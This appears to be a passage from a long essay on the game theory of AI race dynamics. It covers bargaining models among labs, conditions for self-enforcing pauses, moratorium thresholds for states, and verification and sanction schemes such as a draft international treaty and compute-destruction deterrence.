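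This requires the labs to be risk-neutral. A cautious lab would accept a guaranteed share of 0.3 over a 33 percent chance of everything, which leaves a surplus to bargain over. Driesen conjectures that additional equilibria can then return for three parties. The lottery is also a poor model of a limit on AI, because a lab left alone after the others have dropped out has nobody to make an agreement with.

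Each of these approaches gives a definite answer, but the answers differ. In the table, lab 1 proposes first, δ is 0.9, and the last column gives the division that very patient labs would approach. The final row uses the procedure of Chae and Kim, with lab 1 as the central party that must settle with lab 2 before it bargains with lab 3.

| Assumption | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Very patient labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
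| Strategies ignore past offers | 0.369 | 0.332 | 0.299 | equal thirds |
| A lab that accepts can leave | 0.357 | 0.321 | 0.321 | equal thirds |
| Rejection costs only the proposer | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.352 | equal thirds |
| Lab 1 settles with one lab at a time | 0.277 | 0.474 | 0.249 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

Three of the four point to an equal split among patient labs, which is a hint about what to expect when no lab has an advantage. But small changes in procedure matter a lot. *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* also analyzes a series of two-party talks in which one party settles and leaves each time. Its very patient parties approach an equal split, while Chae and Kim's approach shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter. Chae and Kim note another variant, by Cai (2000), in which the order of settlement is not fixed. Each party then holds out for a larger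 share, and agreement can be delayed.

Parties who understood all this would fight over the procedure. *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures* (Mao, 2015) shows how much the order of proposals matters even with only two parties. Suppose each party's discount factor is 0.9, and party A makes the first two proposals, party B the next three and party A the last one, after which the talks end. Party A then gets a share of 0.780, compared with 0.526 when it goes first and they alternate with no deadline. If the two discount factors add up to at least 1, every possible division results from some order of proposals, so a chair who sets the order could decide the result.

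### What defenders of the theorem can answer

Defenders of punishment can concede that the theorem doesn't predict an outcome. To hold to a particular division, labs must all expect that division and the same response when somebody departs from it, but an outsider doesn't need to be able to predict the division.

Critics may doubt that negotiators could keep track of who deserves punishment. Suppose lab 2 has just asked for the whole pie and the others have refused. Lab 2 was following the rules if the standing division already gave it everything because of something lab 1 did earlier, but it was being greedy if the standing division was equal thirds. A negotiator who remembers only the last round can't tell which. Okbay argued that when parties remember a single past round, this confusion eliminates every equilibrium except the stationary one.

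Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017), in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, proved the opposite. If the parties are patient enough, any agreement has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which they accept it in the first round, using strategies that depend only on the previous round. The parties can differ in patience, and they don't need a shared random signal to coordinate. Okbay takes for granted in the proof that an equilibrium offer always passes at once, but Herings and colleagues show that one-round memory can also sustain perpetual delay.

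Okbay's discussion suggests how a short memory can be enough. A proposer could record the whole history of the talks in the far decimal places of its offer, which would barely change the offer. Diplomats would keep minutes instead. Limited memory is therefore a weak objection to the theorem, but answering it doesn't help us choose among the equilibria, since even parties with very short memories can sustain any deal or none.

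Defenders can appeal to what Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that people expect because it stands out and because they think others expect it too. Equal thirds might be focal for three labs of similar size, and a round number or an existing standard might be focal for a common cap. Once all three labs expect equal thirds, Shaked's threats can hold them there, however many other equilibria exist. Experiments can test how often people settle on such a point and whether they punish anyone who departs from it.

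The difficulty in an AI negotiation is that several outcomes stand out, and each lab will probably notice the one that suits it. If three labs own 50, 30 and 20 percent of the chips, the largest will find it natural to cut everyone by the same percentage, which preserves those proportions, while the smallest will find equal allotments more natural. Both proposals are reasonable, and both are simple enough to be focal.

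### What the labs would have to share

Punishment in the talks works only if the labs agree on when to punish and who benefits, so they would first need a public draft that shows every party's terms. Under Shaked's rules, the reward for rejecting a greedy offer goes to the lowest-numbered responder who was offered less than half, so lab 3 can't tell whether it gets the reward unless it knows what lab 2 was offered.

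Parties can still punish deviant offers when offers are private, but they need a different rule. In Baliga and Serrano (1995), *Multilateral bargaining with imperfect information*, responders see only their own shares until they have voted, and those who get an unexpected offer hold optimistic beliefs. The model has one equilibrium agreement when the parties are impatient and a large range of equilibrium payoffs when they are patient. In the strategies that support this range, each responder rejects any offer that reduces its own share. Labs could follow this rule without seeing the full draft, provided each already knew what its share was supposed to be.

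The parties would also need a known order of proposals. In Haller's version the whole pie goes to whoever proposes next, so if two labs each think they are next, both expect to receive it. Informal talks between company heads or heads of government have no such order, and anyone may circulate a new text at any time.

The hardest part would be agreeing on which offers count as deviant. That is easy when the labs are dividing a pie, because a greedy proposer asks for a bigger slice. Terms on AI are harder to compare. If a lab whose parent company runs a taxi fleet proposed an exemption for self-driving cars, the others might think it sensible, or they might think it as greedy as a demand for extra chips.

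If the labs read the norm differently, punishment can produce a deadlock even when all of them follow Shaked's strategies faithfully. Suppose labs 1, 2 and 3 have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the chips. Lab 1 thinks the norm is to keep those proportions, while labs 2 and 3 think it is equal thirds. Lab 1 proposes 50-30-20. Labs 2 and 3 consider this greedy, so lab 2 rejects it and in the next round claims the whole pie as its reward. Lab 1 believes its own offer was proper, so it considers lab 2 greedy and thinks the whole pie is now due to lab 1. It refuses lab 2's proposal, and refuses again when lab 3 proposes to give lab 2 everything. In round 4 lab 1 claims the whole pie and lab 2 refuses. This can continue forever, with each lab convinced that it is enforcing the agreed norm.

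The labs could try to prevent this by agreeing beforehand how to count compute and which division to start from. But each lab would want the starting point that favors it, so they would have to bargain over that too, again with three parties and no agreed norm.

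## The view that shared danger and the threat of renewed racing are enough

If the labs settle on a norm and sign an agreement, the rewards for rejecting greedy offers no longer matter, and any lab can train in secret or walk out. Some economists and philosophers think the agreement could still hold, because if one party breaks it, the others can start racing again, and a race is dangerous for everyone in it, including the leader.

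### What a lab gains and loses by breaking out

Let K be what a lab gets in each round while everyone keeps the agreement, T what it gets in the round when it breaks out alone, and Q what it gets in each round once everyone is racing. The lab has no reason to break out if

T − K ≤ (K − Q) × δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the one-time gain. The right side is the loss of K − Q in every later round, because δ + δ² + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Solving for δ gives

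δ ≥ (T − K)/(T − Q).

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated game with an AI partner, uses this form of the condition. With the experiment's payoffs, the condition requires a δ of at least 0.35, and the players had a δ of 0.8.

Suppose three labs each get 6 a round under the agreement and 4 a round in a race, and a lab that breaks out gets 10 in that round. Breaking out gains the lab 4 immediately, but it then loses 2 in every later round. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, those later losses are worth 18 today, so the lab stays in the agreement. With δ = 0.6 they are worth only 3, so it leaves. The threshold is δ = 2/3. A round lasts as long as the other labs take to respond, so slow detection lowers δ, just as impatience does.

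The condition must hold for each of the three labs separately, which limits the splits they can sustain. The agreement gives the labs 6 more units a round in total than racing would, and the talks decide how much each lab gets. Shaked's threats could make the labs sign a 98-1-1 split. But a lab with 1 percent gets only 0.06 more a round than it would by racing. If breaking out is still worth 10 to that lab, it gains 5.94 at once and loses 0.54 later, so it breaks out immediately.

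To comply, a lab needs at least (1 − δ)(T − Q) a round more than it gets from racing. With δ = 0.9 that is 0.6, a tenth of the gains. With δ = 0.6 it is 2.4, so the three labs together would need 7.2 when only 6 is available, and no division could survive. The compliance stage therefore removes the most lopsided of the deals that threats during the talks can support, and it removes all of them if the labs are impatient enough.

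Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. If every lab expects the others to race, none gains by slowing down alone, so permanent racing is an equilibrium too. The condition also assumes no known last round. If the labs knew that round 20 was the last, nothing would deter a breakout in round 20, so nobody would have a reason to hold back in round 19, and so on back to the start. Labs that expect someone to build a decisive system by a certain date are close to this situation.

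*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for short horizons, but it replaces subgame perfection with a weaker test. Each player chooses once how reliably to follow the rule "cooperate until someone defects", and doesn't reconsider each round. Cooperation over H rounds then holds if the one-time gain from defecting is no more than (H − 1)/2 times the loss per round. With the payoffs above, five rounds would be enough. The argument extends to groups of any size that contribute to a common good.

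### A race against a safety threshold

An AI race differs from a repeated game, in which every round looks the same, because the labs' capabilities accumulate and the danger may too. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this kind of accumulation.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparation, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the gap grows. Existing capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous until it catches up, so a pause doesn't remove the risk at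 once.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they both develop at full speed. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If tied firms are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, and if they are too far above it, they race. When one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up and the leader does whatever serves it best, which often means waiting.

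The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the real, possibly rising, risk. If the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that risk.

Two cutoffs separate the possible cases. A firm that slows down gives up 1 − g in speed. If its rival also slows down, the firm loses (1 − g)(α − β) in growth, because the rival's slower progress does it less harm. If the firm slows down alone, it loses (1 − g)α.

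- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
- Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

In these equilibria, firms base their decisions only on the current state (the two capabilities and the safety threshold) and ignore how they got there.

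In this example, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 40 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 30 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed. Firms discount at 15 percent a year, so δ is about 0.86 for a one-year round. The cutoffs are then 5 and 20 percent a year. The table assumes a constant risk above the threshold and measures value in years of current profit.

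| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | racing and pacing |
| 25% | 3.3 | 10 | pacing |

At a yearly risk of 10 percent, both firms would be much better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, which uses different numbers, a leader just at the threshold slows down until its rival catches up, hoping the rival will then pace too, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, a small difference but enough to keep the race going.

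Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the reduction in disaster risk is worth more to it than the lead it gives up.

A higher hazard, faster safety progress and more patience all favor pacing in this model. Faster safety progress helps because firms give up less growth when they follow a faster threshold. If safety moved at 80 percent of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 8 percent a year. Patience matters only when the danger rises with distance, since patient firms give more weight to the worst years of a race.

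All of this depends on safety not having fallen too far behind. In the example with a 10 percent yearly risk, tied firms will pause if safety needs less than about 3.2 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they prefer to race, because during a pause they would face the same yearly risk without the growth. An agreement that would enforce itself if the parties started early may therefore not do so if they start late.

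The firms also count only their own lost profits. They would pace at lower levels of danger if they cared about everyone else a disaster would harm.

### What the threat of racing adds

Firms can also remember a breach and punish it. Under what economists call a grim trigger, both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is then a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing. The proof requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, which is 20 percent a year in the example. At higher hazards, the threat to race forever may not be credible, but the firms don't need it.

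The condition is easier to meet than the one for the repeated game, because a firm sees its rival speed up and can respond at once. The deviant never gets a round of profiting alone, so T − K drops out and the condition depends only on how K compares with Q. With the profits described above, the grim trigger sustains pacing at exactly the same levels of danger as the pacing profile, which has no memory, so in this model it is mainly the danger that sustains pacing.

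Fudenberg and Koh show that when risk is low and firms discount the future steeply enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium starting from a tie at the threshold is a perpetual race. Under these conditions, no system of rewards and punishments can slow the firms down.

They also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in all subgame perfect equilibria. A tied firm at the threshold can always guarantee itself the payoff from racing. It can do better by pausing, because its rival then sets the frontier and has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. Each firm can count on this higher payoff at a later tie, which raises the payoff it can guarantee itself at an earlier one, and so on. A path so dangerous that it leaves the firms with less than this guaranteed payoff can't be an equilibrium.

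These bounds hold only if firms are very impatient. In the illustration, the perpetual-race result requires the discount rate and the effective hazard to add up to more than 250 percent a year. The ceiling on disaster requires a discount rate above 40 percent and safety progress at more than half of full speed. For firms with ordinary patience, the bounds do not narrow the range of possible equilibria.

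Some of those equilibria are less safe than pacing. If the risk is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, and the discount rate and the risk add up to less than α, as in the example at 10 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and both prefer it to pacing. An agreement between profit-seeking firms could therefore enforce itself and still accept a risk of disaster that the rest of the world would not accept.

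### Hidden progress

The trigger works because each firm sees what the other is doing. In practice, labs have internal systems that outsiders learn about only later. In a variant of the model, a system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly switches to full speed builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. If both race at full speed from then on, the rival never closes the gap.

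Pacing fails at any detection lag when the effective hazard is low, and holds at any lag when the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. In between, it holds only up to a maximum lag, which depends heavily on the danger. In the illustration, with a yearly risk of 10 percent, a firm gains from secretly racing only if it can stay hidden for more than about three years and four months. With a risk of 6 percent, eight months is enough. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

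### When a state would choose a moratorium

States might stop racing without any threat of punishment if they feared the technology enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examined this possibility with a game that two states play only once, so neither can punish the other afterward. A frontrunner and a laggard in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field, each choose to race or pause.

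A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. A winner that paused always keeps control, while one that raced keeps it with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85 based on expert surveys.

Winning depends on the frontrunner's capability lead, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner loses with probability

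P = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)).

A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner prefers to pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

The bracket compares what the state could win by racing with the extra risk it would run, and the next factor reflects how much speed racing adds. The condition includes P because racing helps the frontrunner only when it would otherwise have lost. The laggard's condition is the same, except that 1 − P, its own chance of losing, replaces P.

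If the rival races, pausing takes a greater fear of catastrophe. The frontrunner then pauses when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1,

and the laggard again uses 1 − P. The table gives the values of C at which each state switches to pausing, for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
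|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | always pauses | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

Suppose two states are level and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3). Each state then pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust. If C = 1, both states race (Preemption). If C = 10, both pause whatever they expect (Safe Harmony). If C = 3 but one state leads by 0.2, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it (Subversion).

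A lead therefore makes the frontrunner more willing to stop and the laggard less willing, and a moratorium needs both to agree. Other changes move the thresholds for both states. At parity, a mutual pause becomes stable at C = 1.59. That threshold drops to 0.81 if the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, and to 0.76 if uncertainty doubles. It rises to 2.93 if racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent.

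Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing expert letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. These are fairly weak evidence about C, which measures how leaders weigh losing control against losing to a rival. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

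### Danger to the winner

A state might accept the risk of a race if winning brought lasting dominance. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing would not be worth the risk even for the likely winner. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task.

The winner would face several dangers at once. Its own system might escape control. Someone might misuse it, or a rival that was about to lose might start a war first. Rapid change might destabilize society, or people might gradually hand over power to AI without anyone intending it. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of losing control of a misaligned system. A race also leaves less time for politics and institutions to adapt, and it makes safety tests less useful, because a racing state can't stop after a failed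 test without falling behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race would dominate. A small lead may not give military superiority, and rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data center before the lead becomes large.

They present the argument in a series of payoff tables, using the numbers only as rankings. At first, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. The dangers of a race then cut the value of mutual racing to 1. Doubts about dominance reduce racing alone to 3, and the benefits of cooperation raise mutual restraint to 5. The result is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too.

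Taken literally, these numbers can go into the repeated-game condition. The δ needed to sustain restraint starts at 1/2, falls to 1/3 once mutual racing is worth 1, and reaches zero when racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. The tables may understate the case, since a state that races alone can lose control of its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from racing alone only because of their doubts about dominance.

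In every version, though, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Holding back alone is always worth 0, while mutual racing is worth 2 in the first table and 1 in the later ones. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race, and say such certainty is unrealistic. They don't rely on shared danger alone, and they consider verification and enforcement central if breaking out is more tempting than they think.

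Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that a worse shared catastrophe doesn't slow a race. In Tan's model, two players are already racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. A catastrophe would hit both of them whoever caused it, so the harm lowers a player's payoff equally whether that player deploys first or waits, and doesn't affect the choice. Making the catastrophe worse only widens the range of conditions in which both deploy at an expected loss.

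The disagreement is about whether slowing down makes a disaster less likely. If the rival will deploy anyway, as Tan assumes, waiting doesn't reduce the risk. Waiting does reduce it in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, because the rival slows down too. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that found stable cooperation when the danger exceeds the advantage of being first, and notes that the study models the choice before the race begins. Shared danger is therefore better at preventing a race than at stopping one in which neither side still expects the other to slow down.

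### If the parties disagree about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that puts the yearly risk at 3 percent values racing at 12.5 and pacing at 10, so renewed racing would not punish it. Its rival may put the risk at 10 percent and want very much to pace, but has nothing to threaten the firm with.

The moratorium thresholds have the same problem. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work, but each threshold depends only on the state's own view. With a lead of 0.1, a more frightened frontrunner with a C of 10 pauses whatever happens. A less frightened laggard with a C of 2 is below its threshold of 2.79, so it races to overtake the frontrunner whatever happens.

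Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, shows that one reckless party is enough to set the level of risk for everyone. In the model, any number of players each choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser limits improve a player's chance of winning a prize, but all players suffer a catastrophe if anyone's limits are looser than an unknown critical level. In equilibrium every player chooses the same limits, because a player that was more careful than the others would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Whether they can sustain a given level of restraint depends only on the player that values winning most relative to survival. A player that thought catastrophe unlikely would behave much like one that placed a high value on winning.

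In Polborn's numerical example, three players who each value winning at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe can hold the risk down to about 6 percent. If one of them values winning at a fifth of that loss, the lowest sustainable risk rises to about 11 percent for all three.

A party may also be unsure how its rival sees the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied an earlier model in which a firm that stops can't restart, news of a stop arrives with a delay, and a rival may be a type that never stops. A firm that saw no danger would look like that type. In one calibration the danger is extreme. Disaster strikes once a year on average while the firms race, and a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent,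 rational firms may stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

These thresholds are low because the danger is so obvious. If the danger were less serious, each firm would have to rely more on the other's good sense. For example, if racing brought disaster at a rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1, the firms would need about 38 percent trust to rule out endless racing.

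### More than two parties

The repeated-game condition and Polborn's results apply to any number of parties. The theorems in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cover only two firms, and the moratorium thresholds, Tan's cancellation and the stag hunt are also two-player results. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-player simplification on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated. That is reasonable for the United States and China but less so for the labs.

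Part of the trigger argument should carry over to three firms. When the firms are tied and two are racing, the third can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the others set the frontier, so it would only lose profit. The threat to race after a breach therefore looks credible in larger groups. The pacing profile is harder to extend. With two firms the leader waits for one follower, but with three it might have to wait for one firm close behind and another far behind. It could prefer to race away from both.

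*Racing to Ruin* contains one result for larger groups. When two firms see each other's stops immediately, the frontier never passes the point at which a firm would want to stop even if its rival's technology stopped advancing. The last firm still racing would stop at that point, so the second-to-last can stop knowing that the last will follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same reasoning works backward through any number of firms. If detection is slow enough, the reasoning fails even for two firms, and endless racing becomes an equilibrium.

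Theoretical results differ on whether more parties make the problem worse. In Polborn's example, the lowest sustainable risk falls from 6.7 percent with two players to 2.6 percent with ten, because a small increase in recklessness is less likely to win the prize against many rivals. Roussel and colleagues, however, expect extra players to make a moratorium harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources toward speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

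The same model gives some support to the hope that restraint can spread. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if one company can convincingly commit to developing more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. But a lab that merely says it has slowed down gives its rivals little reason to follow.

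## The view that verification and organised sanctions are needed

Supporters of a formal agreement think the parties need to be able to check one another's progress, because a party that can hide its progress is tempted to cheat. For example, a lab could let its rivals check how it uses its chips, to convince them that it had slowed down. Supporters also want agreed penalties, because the threat of a return to racing won't deter a party that sees little danger in a race.

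Sanctions and verification could each lower the discount factor δ that labs need to stay in an agreement. In the repeated game, the three labs that get 6 a round under an agreement, 4 in a race and 10 for breaking out alone need a δ of at least 2/3. If the others also cut off a violator's supply of chips, so that it gets only 1 a round after a breach, the threshold drops to (10 − 6)/(10 − 1), or about 0.44. If inspectors instead catch the secret training run early, so that breaking out yields 7, the threshold drops to 1/3. A lab with a δ of 0.6 would leave the original agreement but stay in if either measure were added.

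### A draft treaty

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a full treaty text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states, and would be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would track chips and adjust the detailed limits, subject to a veto by either country. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision. They would normally refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the coalition, which would give reluctant states a reason to join.

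The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers were using for strong models in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Members would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and chips. The compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year, so without that restriction, in three years a run at the limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today.

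Each member would have 120 days to bring every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can enter, so that compliance with the limits can be checked. A cluster counts as large if it has more than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a secret training run using only that many would take about two years to reach the banned level. The draft also provides for asylum for whistleblowers and has the United States and China each run their own intelligence effort, so that neither has to rely on the technical body.

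Pressure on a suspected violator rises in steps. A member that raises a concern gets an acknowledgment within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. If the explanation isn't good enough, the Council can order an inspection, and the inspectors must get access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. Members can also restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may disable the forbidden project, by force if necessary, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

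States that never joined or that left would face the same pressure if they tried to build superintelligence. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

These procedures would work better against small members than against the two leading ones, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected site requires the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Council makes all its proactive decisions by consensus, presumably including a finding that a member broke the treaty. Against each other, the two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on the last-resort measures, which a member can take alone and the Council reviews afterward.

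### Three tasks for the inspectors

A treaty of this kind controls AI by controlling chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break an agreement, the parties must have that capacity under control. They divide the work into three tasks:

- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition** means making sure that every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility.
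- **Detecting hidden capacity** means finding chips that already exist outside monitored facilities.
- **Preventing escape** means making sure that no monitored facility does forbidden work.

All three are easier when a violation requires a huge data center. As training methods improve, a smaller facility is enough, more actors can afford one, and some policies stop working. Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of compute at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

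Suppose a forbidden training run needs 10,000 H100s. A facility of that size is hard to miss, since it draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, about 1,100 H100s will be enough two years later, and a facility that small looks much like an ordinary commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection becomes unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100s, but they can't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owners deliberately hide them. The 10,000 threshold comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

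The other two tasks remain more feasible as the requirement shrinks. Only a few companies make the essential parts of AI chips, so the parties could track new chips or, at worst, halt production. They could also switch off a monitored facility if they weren't sure what it was doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on preventing escape. Their tables list 15 kinds of measures against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and 8 for detecting hidden capacity. Two proposals include no way to find hidden chips. This gap is more worrying than the one in controlling acquisition, because inspectors can only monitor chips they know about.

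The 2025 draft covers all three tasks. Under it, states would declare any cluster above 16 H100s, but nobody could count on finding an undeclared cluster of even 1,000. If 16 chips need two years to reach the banned level of training, 1,000 equally efficient chips need about 12 days. One such run wouldn't produce superintelligence, since developers had already trained at least 50 models above that level by mid-2025. But for small clusters, the treaty would depend heavily on honest declarations and whistleblowers.

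Koopmanschap and Barten cover the detection of violations, but they don't examine how the parties would respond to one or whether that response would deter anyone.

### Threatening the rival's AI projects

The most drastic proposal comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. It describes Plan A, which the group recommends but doesn't predict. The core of the plan is a deal between the United States and China for a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

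The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then track down existing chips and put nearly all of them in data centers that both sides can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The forecasters expect a country secretly using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

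Each government keeps regulating its own companies, and the companies publish their research so that outsiders can check it and competitors can catch up. Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and allow superintelligence only around 2040. Other countries with major AI programs or a role in the chip supply chain also join.

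Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) why this needs a penalty. Computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, so if the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute and go much faster. He therefore wants the data centers built since the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, which would put both countries roughly back where they started.

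Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how sanctions would work under Plan A, in an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips in them would stop working without regular permission from the rival. If one country broke the deal, the other would withdraw that permission and destroy the violator's data centers, expecting to lose its own in return.

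Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a related kind of deterrence in 2025, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have little reason to try, even without a signed deal. To make the threat more reliable and less dangerous, they want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, place data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centers to avoid false alarms. In effect, each state could develop AI only at a pace its rivals would tolerate.

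A state that sabotages a rival's project keeps its own data centers unless the rival strikes back, whereas a state that carries out the penalty under Plan A should expect to lose its own.

### When member-run sanctions count as self-enforcement

An agreement has an outside enforcer if someone who isn't a party to it can impose a penalty regardless of what the parties want. An agreement among labs could have one, because a government can fine a lab or forbid it to train a model. Under the draft treaty and Plan A, the labs' own governments would act as outside enforcers.

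The treaty's technical body has no forces of its own, and the states on the Council pay for it, so any sanction against a state has to come from other states that decide to apply it. The agreement is still self-enforcing if each member prefers to apply the sanctions when a state breaks the agreement, given how the others would respond.

Suppose state A is considering a forbidden training run, and state B expects to lose 10 if nobody stops it. Sanctions that would stop the run would cost B 4 in lost trade, so B would impose them. A can work this out, so it doesn't start the run. If the sanctions would cost B 12 instead, B would rather accept the run, so its threat of sanctions is a bluff, like the refusal of 0.46 in Rubinstein's game.

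A third state could make the threat credible. If state C would impose a loss of 3 on B for failing to punish, B would lose 13 by doing nothing and 12 by punishing, so it would punish. Shaked's strategies similarly keep each party in line by threatening whoever fails to carry out a punishment. But C must then prefer punishing B to doing nothing, and the same applies to any state that has to keep C in line. If the United States and China are the only states strong enough to punish each other, neither faces a third state that could punish it for doing nothing.

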